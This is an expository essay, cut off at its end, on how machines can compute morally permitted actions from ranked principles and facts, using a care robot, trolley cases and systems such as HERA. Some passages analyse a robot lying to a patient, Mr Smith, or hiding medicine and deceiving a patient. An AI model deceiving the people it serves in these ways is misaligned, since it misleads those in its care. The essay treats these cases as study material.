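# Computing morally permitted actions from ranked principles and facts

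## What is to be computed, and from what

An agent that acts under several moral principles needs a way to work out from them what it may do. The principles can conflict, some matter more than others, and which ones apply depends on facts that the agent may know only in part. Philosophers have long discussed this as the problem of conflicting duties. Researchers in machine ethics, the field that looks for workable moral constraints on the behaviour of machines, treat it as a computation. The inputs are the agent's options, a set of ranked principles and the facts. The output is the set of options the agent may take, which can be empty. The agent then has to take this set into account when pursuing its ordinary goals.

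### A care robot with two options

*Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (Baum, Hermanns and Speith, 2019) uses a toy example. A medical care robot looks after up to three patients in a hospital, each in a separate room. Corridors connect the rooms with a charging station, and the robot uses one unit of energy for every unit of distance it travels. Once it starts to recharge, it cannot stop until the battery is full. The patients send requests, and at each decision the robot can either answer a request or recharge.

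Nobody tells the robot how urgent a request is. The designers withhold this on purpose, since patients who could state a priority would be tempted to call everything urgent. The robot has only probabilities for the task that a request may conceal. Speith (2023), in *Building Bridges for Better Machines*, his doctoral thesis, fills in the possible tasks:

| Task | Priority | Energy cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
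| Tidy up | low | 1 to 5 | 1 to 5 |
| Fetch water | low, medium or high | 1 | 1 |
| Fetch a person | low, medium or high | 1 | 3 |
| Give medicine | low or medium | 1 | 1 |
| Resuscitate | high | 5 | 1 |

That makes 34 combinations, 25 of which are kinds of tidying up. The robot's goal is to handle requests without running out of power.

The standard way to program such a robot is to attach rewards to completed tasks and a penalty to a flat battery, and to let it maximise expected utility, the average of the rewards and penalties weighted by their probabilities. If human life matters more than a working robot, the designer sets the reward for a resuscitation above the penalty for a flat battery. Baum and colleagues think this is not enough. Suppose the robot is in room 1, where a patient needs resuscitation now. Its battery has enough charge for the resuscitation but not for the return to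 the charging station afterwards, and further emergencies are likely later in the day. In some versions of this case, recharging has the higher expected utility, so the robot leaves without resuscitating the patient.

They give no figures, so the ones here are only illustrative. Suppose a resuscitation earns a reward of 100, a stranded robot incurs a penalty of 50, and a recharged robot can expect to perform 1.2 later resuscitations that a stranded one would miss. Resuscitating the patient now is worth 100 − 50 = 50, while recharging is worth 1.2 × 100 = 120. Raising the reward to 1,000 widens the gap, to 950 against 1,200, because the reward counts on both sides. Raising the reward works if the robot expects fewer than one later resuscitation. At 0.8, any reward above 250 makes it stay with the patient.

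Baum and colleagues claim only that some ethicists would think it wrong for the robot to leave. Their second argument, meant for everyone else, is that people who saw the robot walk away from a dying patient would not trust it, and a robot that nobody trusts does little good. This argument is about which robot to build, so a consequentialist, who judges actions by their outcomes alone, could accept it without conceding that the robot in room 1 does anything wrong. It also rests on a prediction about the public. The nearest evidence Speith cites is about cars. In studies reviewed by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, people wanted others to drive cars that would sacrifice a passenger for the greater good, but would not drive one themselves.

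A designer could still write a utility function that keeps the robot in the room, by adding a penalty for turning away from a patient in need, large enough to outweigh any number of later rescues. Philosophers have rewritten duty-based theories as theories about outcomes in the same way, by counting obedience to a rule as an outcome. But the penalty is then a moral principle written as a number, and somebody has to get the number right. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, a survey of working systems, describes a robot in which Vanderelst and Winfield implemented Asimov's three laws of robotics as penalties of descending size. The robot worked, but Nallur calls its sense of ethics extremely fragile, because a typing error in the utility code could reverse its priorities. The better case for explicit principles is therefore the practical one that people can state them,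 inspect them and check a machine against them in advance.

### The ingredients

A *world state*, written ω, assigns a value to every fact in the model. For the robot, these facts include the time of day, its position, its energy level, the waiting requests and their underlying tasks. The list is finite, and a fact the designers left off cannot affect the verdict.

The *knowledge state*, written θ, is the part of the world state that the agent knows. The robot knows everything in its model except the tasks behind the requests. With one waiting request, up to 34 world states fit what it knows, and with two, up to 34 × 34 = 1,156. Baum and colleagues assume that the agent has well-founded probabilities for all of these states and set aside cases in which it has no idea how likely they are.

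An *option* is something the agent can do now, and an *action* is an option chosen and performed. Speith adds that options must exclude one another. "Drive from A to B" and "drive aggressively from A to B" cannot both be options, because anyone who drives aggressively from A to B also drives from A to B.

A *principle* is a rule that, given a world state and the options, determines which options are permitted. It is an *applicable principle* in those world states where its condition holds, so that it rules something out. Two principles will do for the robot:

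- The urgency principle: if the task has high priority, answer the request.
- The battery principle: if the battery will not cover both the task and the way back to the charging station, recharge.

Baum and colleagues use a similar pair, but they limit the second principle to low-priority tasks, so the two can never apply together. Without this restriction, the principles conflict in room 1, where the first permits only answering and the second permits only recharging.

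The agent needs a *principle hierarchy* to settle such collisions. This is a ranking of the principles by importance, with ties allowed. Tied principles form one *rank*. In Speith's example, a person must either lie or commit murder. Both are wrong, but the person should lie. The ranking must be total, meaning that each principle stands above, below or level with every other. All the principles may be tied, in which case the hierarchy settles no collisions. If the urgency principle ranks above the battery principle, the robot in room 1 is permitted only to answer.

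The *permitted set*, Perm(ω), contains the options that are still allowed once all the principles and their ranking are applied. Baum and colleagues call the function that computes it from the options and the world state the *deontic filter* ("deontic" means "concerning what ought to be done"). Other designs have since reused the filter with different inputs. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) uses it as a shield around a machine that learns by trial and error. In that design, the filter works from *default rules*, which have the form "if X, then there is reason to do Y" and which a stronger rule can defeat.

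Last comes *goal-directed choice*, the selection of the option that best serves the agent's task. For an option φ the usual measure is

EU(φ | θ) = Σ P(ω′ | φ, θ) · U(ω′),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes ω′, U is the utility of an outcome, and P is its probability if the agent performs φ knowing θ. The probability covers two kinds of ignorance, since the agent may be unsure what state the world is in and also how the world will respond.

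The moral and the goal-directed calculations can disagree. In Speith's version of the resuscitation case, goal-directed choice selects only recharging, but the only permitted action is answering. He holds that the permitted set must then take precedence. How to combine the two calculations in general is a harder question, and Baum and colleagues propose different arrangements for full and partial knowledge.

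### What the facts permit and what the agent can know

Perm(ω) depends on the whole world state, including the parts hidden from the agent. Principles of this kind are *objective*. Speith describes them as written from the standpoint of an omniscient observer, and starts there for two reasons. First, laws and social norms mostly take this form, because the people who make them do not have a particular machine's sensors in mind. Second, it is easier to define perfect behaviour and then look for approximations.

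An agent with partial knowledge may risk doing something forbidden whatever it does, however carefully it applies the principles. Suppose that one request is waiting, and that the robot has enough battery to do the task but not to return. The robot estimates a 10 per cent chance that the patient needs resuscitation and a 90 per cent chance that the room needs tidying. If the patient needs resuscitation, the only permitted action is answering the request, but if the room needs tidying, the only permitted action is recharging. The robot has the same knowledge in both cases, and neither action is permitted in both. Speith compares this with how people treat someone who does wrong through unavoidable ignorance. They consider the act wrong but do not blame the person.

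To act, the robot needs a permitted set that depends on θ. One way to get it is to write *subjective* principles, which refer to the agent's own information. Speith gives each of these a threshold, and the principle applies once the probability of its condition reaches that threshold. If the urgency principle has a threshold of 5 per cent, it applies and the robot must answer the call. If the threshold is 20 per cent, only the battery principle applies and the robot must recharge. The choice of threshold therefore affects what is morally permitted, and the ranking does not determine that choice. The difficulty disappears only where the agent's knowledge settles which of the highest-ranked principles apply, in which case the two permitted sets coincide.

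### From Ross and Rawls to programs

In *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) gave the best-known version of the idea that several moral requirements can bear on one act and that the weightier should win. He called these requirements *prima facie duties*. A prima facie duty is a feature of an act, such as that it keeps a promise, that would make the act one's actual duty if no other morally significant feature counted against it. His list, which he did not claim was complete, has duties of fidelity, reparation, gratitude, justice, beneficence, self-improvement and non-maleficence (not injuring others).

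Ross's list of duties has no fixed ranking. He thought that the duty not to injure is in general more binding than the duty to help, and that promises normally come before benevolence. But someone who has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose should break the promise if doing so would prevent a serious accident. Each duty is "more or less incumbent on me according to the circumstances of the case", and the agent has to study the situation and form an opinion. Ross considered the objection that this leaves no principle for telling which duty takes priority. He replied that those who tell people to produce the most good must also rely on opinion when they compare, say, knowledge with pleasure.

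Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, counts Ross among the intuitionists, his term for those who hold several first principles and have no explicit rule for weighing them. Rawls does not think this view irrational and grants that it may even be true, but he worries that people who accept the same principles can balance them quite differently. He proposes *lexical* priority instead, modeled on alphabetical order. Under his definition, quoted in Whitfield's *The Priority of Liberty*, a principle comes into play only when those before it are either fully met or do not apply. Rawls puts the basic liberties first, so a society may restrict them only for the sake of liberty and never for economic gain, however large. Applied to a choice between two options, the same idea gives *lexicographic comparison*, which compares them on the highest rank first and uses the lower ranks only to break ties.

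A machine can be given a fixed ranking of principles, but not Ross's considered opinion about which duty matters more in a particular case. Either ranking gives a bad result in his own example. If keeping promises ranks above helping, the agent keeps a trivial appointment while people lie injured. If helping ranks above keeping promises, any small favour to a stranger excuses a broken promise. A programmer can avoid both results by writing the circumstances into the conditions ("if the promise is trivial and the accident serious, help"), but whoever writes those conditions must then do much of the weighing that Ross left to judgement.

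Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, tried to have a program learn how to weigh duties. They adopted Ross's view of duties but objected that, without a decision procedure, people can rationalise whatever they feel like doing. Their program, MedEthEx, dealt with one medical dilemma: a competent patient refuses a treatment, and a health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Each action receives a score from −2 to +2 for how far it satisfies or violates each of three duties (avoiding harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy). The program used cases on which ethicists agreed to learn a general rule for when one action is preferable to the other. Four training cases were enough to cover all 18 possible ones. The result is neat, but the domain is very small, and the method can learn only where experts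 already agree. MedEthEx learns its ordering from verdicts, whereas the framework of Baum and colleagues derives verdicts from a ranking that people supply.

### Three demands

Baum and colleagues want a machine that is morally acceptable and "remains useful". This implies three requirements for any method of computing the permitted set.

The method should respect the ranking, which means it never breaks a higher-ranked principle to satisfy a lower-ranked one. If urgency ranks first, a robot that leaves room 1 to save its battery violates this requirement.

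The computation should also leave at least one option permitted in every world state. Baum and colleagues call this requirement *liveness*, because an agent that performs only permitted options must stop when it has none. A situation in which every option is forbidden is a *moral dilemma*, and the robot can easily face one. If the urgency principle and the battery principle have the same rank and both must be satisfied, the permitted set in room 1 is empty. The robot then stands still beside the patient, which is worse than either forbidden option.

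The method should also let the agent choose according to its goals among actions that no principle rules out. A method that allowed the robot only to answer requests, even where no principle ruled out recharging, would break no principle and would never produce an empty set. But the robot would have to set off for every glass of water, even when it might be sensible to recharge first.

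## How facts turn a principle into a verdict on an action

The care robot's two principles are easy to apply because their conditions refer to plain facts about the task and the battery. Many moral principles are harder, because a program has to determine whether a harm would have happened anyway to apply "do no harm", and identify which events the agent's success depends on to apply a ban on using harm as a means. Before anyone can rank principles or settle conflicts between them, they need a procedure that takes one principle and a description of a situation and returns a verdict on each option.

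Researchers often test such procedures on two versions of the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. In the switch case, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path, where the collision stops the trolley and kills him. Both rescues kill one person and save five, but most people accept the first and reject the second.

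### Causal models

*The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, by Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, describes a software library for judging such cases (HERA stands for "hybrid ethical reasoning agents"). The user first builds a *causal agency model*, which contains the agent's actions and options, the possible consequences, an equation for what makes each consequence true, the agent's intentions, and a utility for each action and consequence. Every variable is either true or false and the equations contain no loops, so choosing an option determines all the consequences. A principle is a logical formula, and the software checks whether it holds for a given option.

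In the switch case, let a₁ stand for throwing the switch, c₁ for the death of the one person and c₂ for the deaths of the five. The equations are

c₁ := a₁
c₂ := not a₁

The deaths have utilities of −1 and −5, and the corresponding survivals +1 and +5. The utilitarian principle permits an option if no alternative has a higher total utility. Throwing the switch scores −1 + 5 = 4 and refraining scores 1 − 5 = −4, so the principle permits the bystander only to throw the switch.

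Other principles depend on what causes what. HERA uses a *but-for* test: one fact causes another if both are true and the second becomes false when the user sets the first to false and leaves the rest of the model alone. This test is needed for the *principle of double effect*, an old rule for acts that have both good and bad effects. As HERA implements it, an action must meet five conditions:

1. The action is good or neutral in itself.
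2. The agent intends no bad consequence.
3. The agent intends at least one good consequence.
4. No bad consequence is a means to a good one.
5. The good consequences outweigh the bad ones.

Throwing the switch meets all five conditions. To check the fourth, we set c₁ to false, so that the person on the side track survives. The five people still survive too, so their rescue does not depend on that person's death.

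In another case, a care robot tells the elderly Mr Smith that it will end up in the junkyard unless he starts to exercise. This is a lie, but he believes it, exercises and becomes healthy. The benefit to his health (+5) outweighs the false belief (−1), so the utilitarian principle permits the lie. Double effect forbids it because his health depends on the false belief. A modeller who thinks that lying is wrong in itself can assign the −1 to the act instead. Double effect still forbids the lie, but now the first condition fails. HERA reports which conditions an action meets, and Lindner and colleagues' robot, IMMANUEL, uses this to explain its judgements.

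Another example is an overweight boat that will sink unless the crew throws the biggest person overboard, which would save the other three. That person dies either way. Throwing him overboard therefore does not cause his death under the but-for test, and double effect permits it.

HERA is less clear about refraining, which it treats as an action without direct consequences. The table of results therefore lists double effect as "not applicable" to refraining, but the accompanying discussion calls refraining permissible. It is thus unclear whether the principle permits the only alternative for the robot that may not lie to Mr Smith, or gives no verdict on it.

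### From single actions to whole plans

Robots usually carry out sequences of actions, and judging each step separately can give the wrong verdict. A utilitarian check would reject any step that makes things worse at first, even if a much better result later depends on it. In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel therefore judge the plan as a whole. Their models include events that happen without the agent. In the trolley problem, for example, the trolley moves forward at fixed times whatever the bystander does. Actions and facts both have utilities, and the value of a plan's outcome is the sum of the utilities of all the facts in its final state.

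They define the principles as follows:

- *Utilitarian:* no reachable final state has a higher utility than the one the plan leads to.
- *Do no harm:* every bad fact in the final state would still be there if the agent had skipped any selection of the plan's actions.
- *No harm as a means:* no bad fact in the final state is a means to the goal. A fact is a means if the goal would fail once the modeller deleted that fact from the effects of some selection of the actions.
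- *Double effect:* the same five conditions as in HERA, with "no harm as a means" as the fourth.

In their footbridge model, pushing has a utility of −1 as an act. Pushing changes the large man from "on the bridge" (+1) to "dead on the track" (−1). The final states again score 4 if the agent pushes and −4 if it does not.

| Principle | Diverting the trolley | Pushing the man |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Permitted: the outcome scores 4, against −4 for doing nothing | Permitted: the outcome scores 4, against −4 for doing nothing |
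| Do no harm | Forbidden: the man on the side track would live if the bystander left the switch alone | Forbidden: the man would live if nobody pushed him |
| No harm as a means | Permitted: the five survive even if the one death is deleted from the model | Forbidden: the five die if "dead on the track" is deleted from the effects of pushing |
| Double effect | Permitted: diverting is neutral in itself, the death is not a means, and the total is positive | Forbidden: pushing is bad in itself, and the death is a means |

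Only the last two principles match the common reaction to the two cases. The utilitarian principle gives the same verdict in both because it depends only on the totals, and do-no-harm forbids both rescues. Do-no-harm always permits doing nothing, because an empty plan has no actions to skip. Lindner and colleagues also formalise a stricter principle, based on Asimov's first law of robotics, that forbids a plan if another plan would avoid at least one of the harms in its final state. In both trolley cases, this principle forbids every plan, including doing nothing.

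The definition refers to "any selection of the plan's actions" because comparing the plan only with doing nothing can miss a harm. Suppose a plan first removes a harm and later brings it back. The result is no worse than if the agent had done nothing, but the harm would have stayed away if the agent had skipped only the last step, so the definition forbids the plan. Checking actions one at a time can similarly miss a means. If someone switches on a lamp and also lights a candle to make an object visible, deleting the light from either action alone leaves the object visible. It disappears from view only if the light from both is deleted.

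Checking every selection is expensive. A plan with 20 actions has 2²⁰ of them, slightly more than a million. Lindner and colleagues work out how hard it is, in the worst case, to check a given plan against each principle:

- Checking that no action is bad in itself takes polynomial time, since one pass through the plan is enough.
- Do-no-harm, no-harm-as-a-means and double effect are co-NP-complete. One well-chosen selection can prove that a plan violates the principle, but there is no known method that always avoids an exponentially growing search for it.
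- The utilitarian and Asimovian principles are PSPACE-complete, which makes them as hard as planning itself. The checker has to establish that no other plan, of whatever length, does better.

Utilitarianism is in the hardest class in the table, even though it looks like the simplest principle because it only adds up numbers. Computational difficulty doesn't matter for a bystander with one switch, but a robot with a long plan and little time may have to settle for an approximate check.

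### Permission by default

*Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2015) represents the same cases in *answer set programming*. The programmer writes facts and rules, and a solver finds the sets of conclusions that fit them. In the model, events on a timeline make facts true or false. Some events are actions, and others happen automatically once their preconditions hold. If the agent diverts the trolley at time 0, it rolls along the side track and hits the one person at time 4. If the agent pushes the onlooker instead, the trolley hits him at time 2 and stops before it reaches the five.

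The program finds causes by following the chain of events that actually happened, which avoids a well-known fault in the but-for test. If Suzy shatters a bottle with a rock, but Billy would have shattered it with his own rock if she hadn't, the but-for test does not count her throw as a cause. The timeline contains her throw and not Billy's, so the program counts her as responsible. By the same reasoning, throwing the man off the sinking boat causes his death, contrary to what HERA's test implies.

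Prevention needs its own definition because a prevented event never appears on the timeline. Berreby and colleagues say that one event prevents another if it removes a precondition somewhere in the chain leading to the other event, all the remaining preconditions hold, and the other event does not occur. They use this definition to write the ban on bad means as a set of rules, one of which forbids an action that leads to an undesirable event which in turn prevents another undesirable event. Pushing breaks this rule because the crash that kills the onlooker prevents the crash that would kill the five. Diverting the trolley does not break it because the five are safe as soon as the trolley leaves the main track.

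This approach differs from classical logic mainly in that new information can overturn a conclusion. People reason this way when they assume that a bird can fly, then drop the assumption when they learn that it is a penguin. Answer set programs allow such revision because their "not" means "there is no proof that". *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2017) uses this "not" in its rule that an action is permitted if nothing shows that it is impermissible.

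Suppose the program has facts about the five people on the main track but none about anyone on the side track. No rule counts against diverting, so diverting is permitted. Now someone adds the fact that six people are standing on the side track. A rule that compares the number harmed with the number saved then applies, and diverting is no longer permitted, even though the moral rules are the same.

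Permitting every action until something shows that it is forbidden fits how people reason about extenuating circumstances and side effects. It also means that a missing fact can make a harmful action permitted. If the program has no record of the people on the side track, it will let the agent divert the trolley into them. A designer could instead forbid every action until something shows that it is permitted. The agent would then be safer but would often have no permitted action.

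### Test propositions

In *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) separate the roles of morality and fact differently. They derive a *test proposition* from a principle and a proposed action. This is a claim about the world that must be true for the action to be ethical. Observation, possibly aided by machine learning, then determines whether it is true.

They judge an action together with the agent's reasons for it, in the form "if C, then do A". Their *generalisation principle* requires that agent a can rationally believe that its reasons would still hold if everyone who had them acted in the same way. In symbols,

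◇ₐ P( ∀x (C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a) ),

where ◇ₐ means "a can rationally believe that", P means "it is physically possible that", and C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x) means that x regards C as justifying A.

One example is a man who steals a watch from an open display because he wants it and can get away with it. The test proposition is that he could still get away with it if everyone with those two reasons stole. The proposition is false because shops would install better security, so the theft is unethical. A researcher could check it by asking shop owners how they would react to widespread theft. Similarly, an ambulance is not permitted to use its siren on every trip just to arrive sooner if drivers would start to ignore sirens once all ambulances did the same.

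Popular attitudes can matter in these tests, but only as facts. In some places, drivers join a busy road without waiting for a gap, and other drivers expect this and make room. Elsewhere, the same manoeuvre would surprise people and could cause an accident. The principle of maximising utility can give different verdicts in the two places because drivers will act differently. Their approval or disapproval carries no moral authority by itself.

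This is how Kim and colleagues keep "ought" apart from "is". They hold that facts about behaviour imply how someone should behave only when combined with a moral premise. A machine that learns its values from people will also learn their prejudices, as Microsoft's chatbot Tay did when Twitter users fed it racist messages. They think learning from experts, as MedEthEx did, is not enough either, because experiments have found that professional ethicists' judgements about cases are as vulnerable to bias as other people's.

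The generalisation test depends heavily on how the reasons are stated. Suppose the thief says that he steals only from this shop, and only while the guard is at lunch. Hardly anyone else would have exactly those reasons, so shops would have no cause to change their security and the theft would pass. Kim and colleagues prevent this by asking for the most general conditions that the agent takes to justify the action. This is sensible, but somebody has to work out those conditions, and in a machine they depend on whoever writes the rules.

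Their *autonomy principle* has a different weakness. Roughly, it forbids an action that the agent must regard as incompatible with someone else's ethical plans, unless that person has consented. In their example, a pedestrian runs in front of a car while another car follows close behind. Failing to brake is incompatible with whatever the pedestrian was planning to do. Braking might cause a collision, but the driver can rationally believe that it won't, even if a safe stop is improbable, so the driver must brake. The driver would have to brake even if this had a 90 per cent chance of seriously injuring the driver behind, because the test depends only on whether a safe stop is possible.

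### Principles that need the whole list of options

The utility test of Kim and colleagues compares an action with every available alternative that passes their other two tests. Without that list, it gives no answer. Limarga, Song and colleagues, in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Properties for Consequentialist Machine Ethics*, a paper from the 2024 IJCAI conference on artificial intelligence, build this into the definition of a principle. For them, a principle is a function that takes a whole set of plans, Π, and selects the permitted ones. The utilitarian principle selects

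{π ∈ Π : goodness(π) ≥ goodness(π′) for all π′ ∈ Π}.

A new option can therefore make an old one impermissible without changing anything about it. Suppose the bystander in the switch case discovers an emergency brake that would stop the trolley and save all six people. Braking scores 6 on the utilities used above. Diverting still scores 4, but the utilitarian principle now forbids it.

Double effect, as Lindner and colleagues formalise it for plans, still permits the bystander to divert the trolley, because the act is neutral, the death is not a means, and the total is positive. So the principle permits the bystander to kill someone when a harmless alternative is available. This is a serious gap, and closing it requires a further condition that compares the options.

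Limarga and colleagues examine five principles, and only one, which they call hedonism, can be applied to a plan without considering the alternatives. It permits any plan that leaves things better than they were at the start. Their three principles about harm all depend on the alternatives, because a harm doesn't count against a plan if every other plan would also result in it.

In one example, a robot in a burning building can evacuate the employees, put out the fire or call the fire department, in various orders. Employees will be injured unless it evacuates them immediately, and the building will be damaged unless it fights the fire immediately. If only injuries count as harm, the harm-avoidance principle permits the five plans that start with evacuation. If damage to the building counts equally, it permits none, because each harm is avoidable but no plan avoids both. But if the list includes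 only the plans that start with evacuation, the damage is unavoidable. The principle excuses unavoidable harm, so it permits all five. Whoever draws up the list of options can therefore change the moral verdict by leaving some out.

Principles with similar names can also differ on this point. The "no new harm" principle of Limarga and colleagues is meant to forbid an agent from actively causing harm, but its formula compares only the states before and after. If doing nothing is one of the available actions in the switch case, the formula forbids both options, because the one death and the five deaths are each new and avoidable. The do-no-harm principle in the trolley table permits doing nothing, because it depends on what the agent's own actions changed.

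### What the description already decides

A program's verdict may simply repeat a moral judgement that the programmer wrote into the description of the case. Berreby and colleagues make this objection to an earlier trolley program by Pereira and Saptawijaya, which had separate labels for intentional and unintentional killing and a rule against the intentional kind. The programmers themselves labelled the killing in the footbridge case intentional, so the program never derived why pushing a person differs from diverting the trolley. The program also needed new rules for every new case.

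The program describes the world without moral terms and puts the ethics in a separate layer. Nothing on its timeline is labelled "intentional", so the program uses the order of events to derive that the onlooker's death is a means. The 2017 version has separate modules for events, causes, what is good and what is right, so a user can replace one and keep the others.

A medical example shows what such a replacement does. A doctor can give 100 patients one of three experimental treatments:

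| Treatment | Cured | Killed | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 | 20 | 65 |
| Beta | 30 | 25 | 45 |
| Gamma | 50 | 30 | 20 |

Of the 50 patients whom gamma cures, 30 survive only because they receive organs from the 30 who die. If the good consists in being helpful, cures count for a treatment and deaths count against it. The totals are −5, 5 and 20, so act utilitarianism permits only gamma. If the good consists in respecting the right to life, unchanged patients also count in favour, since nobody has violated their right. The totals become 60, 50 and 40, so act utilitarianism permits only alpha. Double effect forbids gamma on both accounts, because some of its cures depend on deaths. The medical facts are the same throughout, so act utilitarianism's verdicts on alpha and gamma can only have changed because the account of the good changed.

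This is a good answer to the complaint about labels, but the description still isn't neutral. For example, whoever writes it must decide whether an act is bad in itself. Lindner and colleagues give pushing a utility of −1, while Berreby and colleagues treat pushing as neutral and only its result as bad. This choice doesn't change the verdict in the footbridge case, because the fourth condition of double effect forbids pushing either way.

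That condition depends on how the modeller divides up the facts. In the footbridge model of Lindner and colleagues, "dead on the track" is a single fact. Deleting it takes the man off the track, so the trolley rolls on and the five die, and his death therefore counts as a means. But a modeller could instead write two facts, "on the track" and "dead". Deleting only "dead" leaves his body blocking the trolley, and the five survive. His death is then a side effect, so no-harm-as-a-means permits pushing him. If pushing is also neutral in itself, double effect permits it too.

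HERA's boat model already separates the facts in this way. Removing the man's weight keeps the boat afloat, and his death is a separate consequence. In the timeline of Berreby and colleagues, by contrast, a single event, the crash, both kills the onlooker and stops the trolley. None of these descriptions contains moral words, and each is a reasonable account of what happens.

A description can also leave out a detail that matters. In *Dyadic Obligations over Complex Actions as Deontic Constraints in the Situation Calculus*, Claßen and Delgrande point out that models of action usually record that an agent closed a door but not whether it did so gently, even though a social rule may be about exactly that. They propose a notation for adding such details when they become relevant, but a modeller still has to notice that a detail is relevant.

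People still build most of these models by hand, which Lindner and colleagues list as a limitation of HERA. But a critic can find the line responsible for a verdict, change it and run the program again, which a bare label does not allow. Designers could also describe the same case in several reasonable ways and run each version before relying on a verdict. If the answer changes when "dead on the track" is split into two facts, the principle does not yet determine whether the agent may push.

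## The view that the highest applicable principle decides

When several principles apply at once, the agent has to combine their verdicts. The simplest way is to follow the most important one and ignore the rest. Baum and colleagues build their deontic filter on this rule.

### How the filter works

On this view, a principle is a conditional, c → o, where c is its condition and o orders the options from most to least acceptable, with ties allowed. The principle permits only the options ranked highest in this ordering.

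Suppose a patient is in pain. A principle for this situation might rank giving the prescribed painkiller and calling a nurse equally high, sitting with the patient lower, and leaving the room lowest. It permits the robot to do either of the first two and forbids the others. The filter doesn't use the fact that leaving is worse than sitting with the patient. Speith usually lists the permitted options directly, because people don't normally think or talk about principles as orderings of options. He sees one use for ranking the lower options, which is to provide a fallback when tied principles conflict.

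Given a world state ω, the filter works as follows:

1. Find the principles that apply in ω.
2. Keep only those with the highest rank among them.
3. For each of these principles, take the set of options it permits.
4. Return the options that are in every one of these sets.

In symbols,

Perm(ω) = ⋂ Perm_ψ(ω), taken over all ψ in Ψ_max(ω),

where Ψ_max(ω) contains the highest-ranked applicable principles and Perm_ψ(ω) contains the options that principle ψ permits. The formula in Baum and colleagues' paper has the intersection range over permitted options instead of principles, but this looks like a slip, and Speith prints it correctly. If no principle applies, the agent may choose any option.

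For example, suppose an agent has the options w, x, y and z, and its first-ranked principle does not apply. Two principles share the second rank. One permits only w and x, and the other permits only x and y. A third-ranked principle permits only z. The filter returns x, the only option that both second-ranked principles permit, and does not use the third-ranked principle. If the tied principles had no permitted option in common, the permitted set would be empty, a case that Baum and colleagues leave aside.

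### The care robot's three cases

For the care robot, Baum and colleagues suggest a filter with three cases:

- If the task has high priority, the robot may only answer the request.
- If the task has low priority and the battery will not cover both the task and the way back to the charging station, the robot may only recharge.
- In all other cases, it may do either.

The table applies this filter to four requests, using the energy requirements from Speith's list of tasks and assuming that the charging station is two units away. The last column shows what happens if the battery principle covers tasks of every priority and ranks below the urgency principle.

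| Task | Priority | Battery | Task plus return | Battery principle for low priority only | Battery principle for all priorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resuscitate | high | 6 | 5 + 2 = 7 | answer | answer |
| Tidy up | low | 4 | 3 + 2 = 5 | recharge | recharge |
| Fetch water | low | 4 | 1 + 2 = 3 | either | either |
| Give medicine | medium | 2 | 1 + 2 = 3 | either | recharge |

The resuscitation is the emergency in room 1. When the task is fetching water, no principle applies, so the robot follows its ordinary goals. The filter has a gap for medium-priority tasks such as delivering medicine. These fall under "all other cases", so the robot may strand itself to deliver medicine that could have waited.

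The ranking matters only in the last column, where both principles apply to the resuscitation and urgency prevails.

Speith adds a condition to the urgency principle, requiring that the battery hold enough charge for the task itself. Suppose a patient needs resuscitation, which uses 5 units, and the robot has only 4. Under the original filter, the robot must still answer the request, although it cannot finish the job. Under Speith's version, neither principle applies, so the robot may answer or recharge. The sensible response would be to call a nurse, but the robot does not have that option.

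### Why let one rank decide?

Baum and colleagues want "hard guarantees" in advance about what a machine will do, and the filter is well suited to providing them. If the urgency principle is the only one at the top rank, a robot that knows a request is urgent will always answer it. An inspector can establish this without reading the other principles, and it remains true if someone later adds more at lower ranks.

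Weights would make the inspector's task harder. If urgency counted for 10 points and each minor consideration for 1, the robot could leave the patient because of eleven minor considerations. The inspector would have to find out whether eleven could ever occur at once.

There is also a moral argument for letting one rank decide. In Speith's example, a person must either lie or commit murder, and the choice seems no harder if avoiding the murder takes a hundred lies. Someone who thinks that avoiding lies, however many, could never justify a murder needs a method in which lies cannot together outweigh a murder, such as the filter.

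Its verdicts are also easy to trace. If a relative asks why the robot did not recharge, the answer is that the task had high priority and that the urgency principle ranks first. Anyone who disagrees can dispute the fact, the principle or its rank without having to reconstruct how the robot balanced twenty considerations.

### A principle ignored for no reason

The filter uses only the highest applicable principle, which makes it easy to check but also means it can permit an action that breaks a lower principle even when the agent could follow both. In an example that is not from Baum and colleagues or from Speith, an agent has three options, a, b and c. The top principle forbids c, and a lower one forbids b. Both apply, so the filter uses only the top principle and returns a and b. But a breaks neither principle, so the principles don't conflict and there is no reason to permit b.

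Suppose a patient refuses to take medicine. The robot can explain why the medicine matters (a), hide it in the patient's food and lie about it (b), or hold the patient down (c). The top principle forbids force and the lower one forbids deceit. The filter permits deceit, and if deceit is quicker than explanation, the robot may well choose it to achieve its goal.

If the robot loses its arms, it can no longer use force, so the ban on force has nothing to rule out and no longer applies. The ban on deceit becomes the highest applicable principle, and the robot may only explain. Giving the robot arms would therefore make lying permissible.

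This problem also arises in ordinary cases. A ban on something the agent could do at any time always applies, so the filter never reaches the principles below it. Speith presents Asimov's laws of robotics as a template for ranked principles. The First Law forbids a robot to injure people, the Second requires it to obey orders, and the Third requires it to protect itself. A strong robot working among people could nearly always injure someone, so the First Law would nearly always apply and the filter would hardly ever require the robot to obey an order. Asimov's wording avoids this because orders are binding "except where such orders would conflict with the First Law", so a robot ordered to fetch a glass of water has to fetch it if it can do so without hurting anyone.

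Rawls's lexical priority also differs from the filter here. Explanation and deceit both fully comply with the ban on force, so under lexical priority the ban on deceit would decide between them.

The original care robot example has only two options, so the problem doesn't appear in it. Once a principle rules out one option, only the other is left, and lower principles make no difference.

A designer could avoid the bad result by changing the top principle's internal ordering, so that explanation comes first, deceit second and force last. The top class would then contain only explanation. But the ban on force would include the ban on deceit, and in a longer hierarchy every principle would have to include all those ranked below it, which would make the ranking redundant.

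### Going down the ranks

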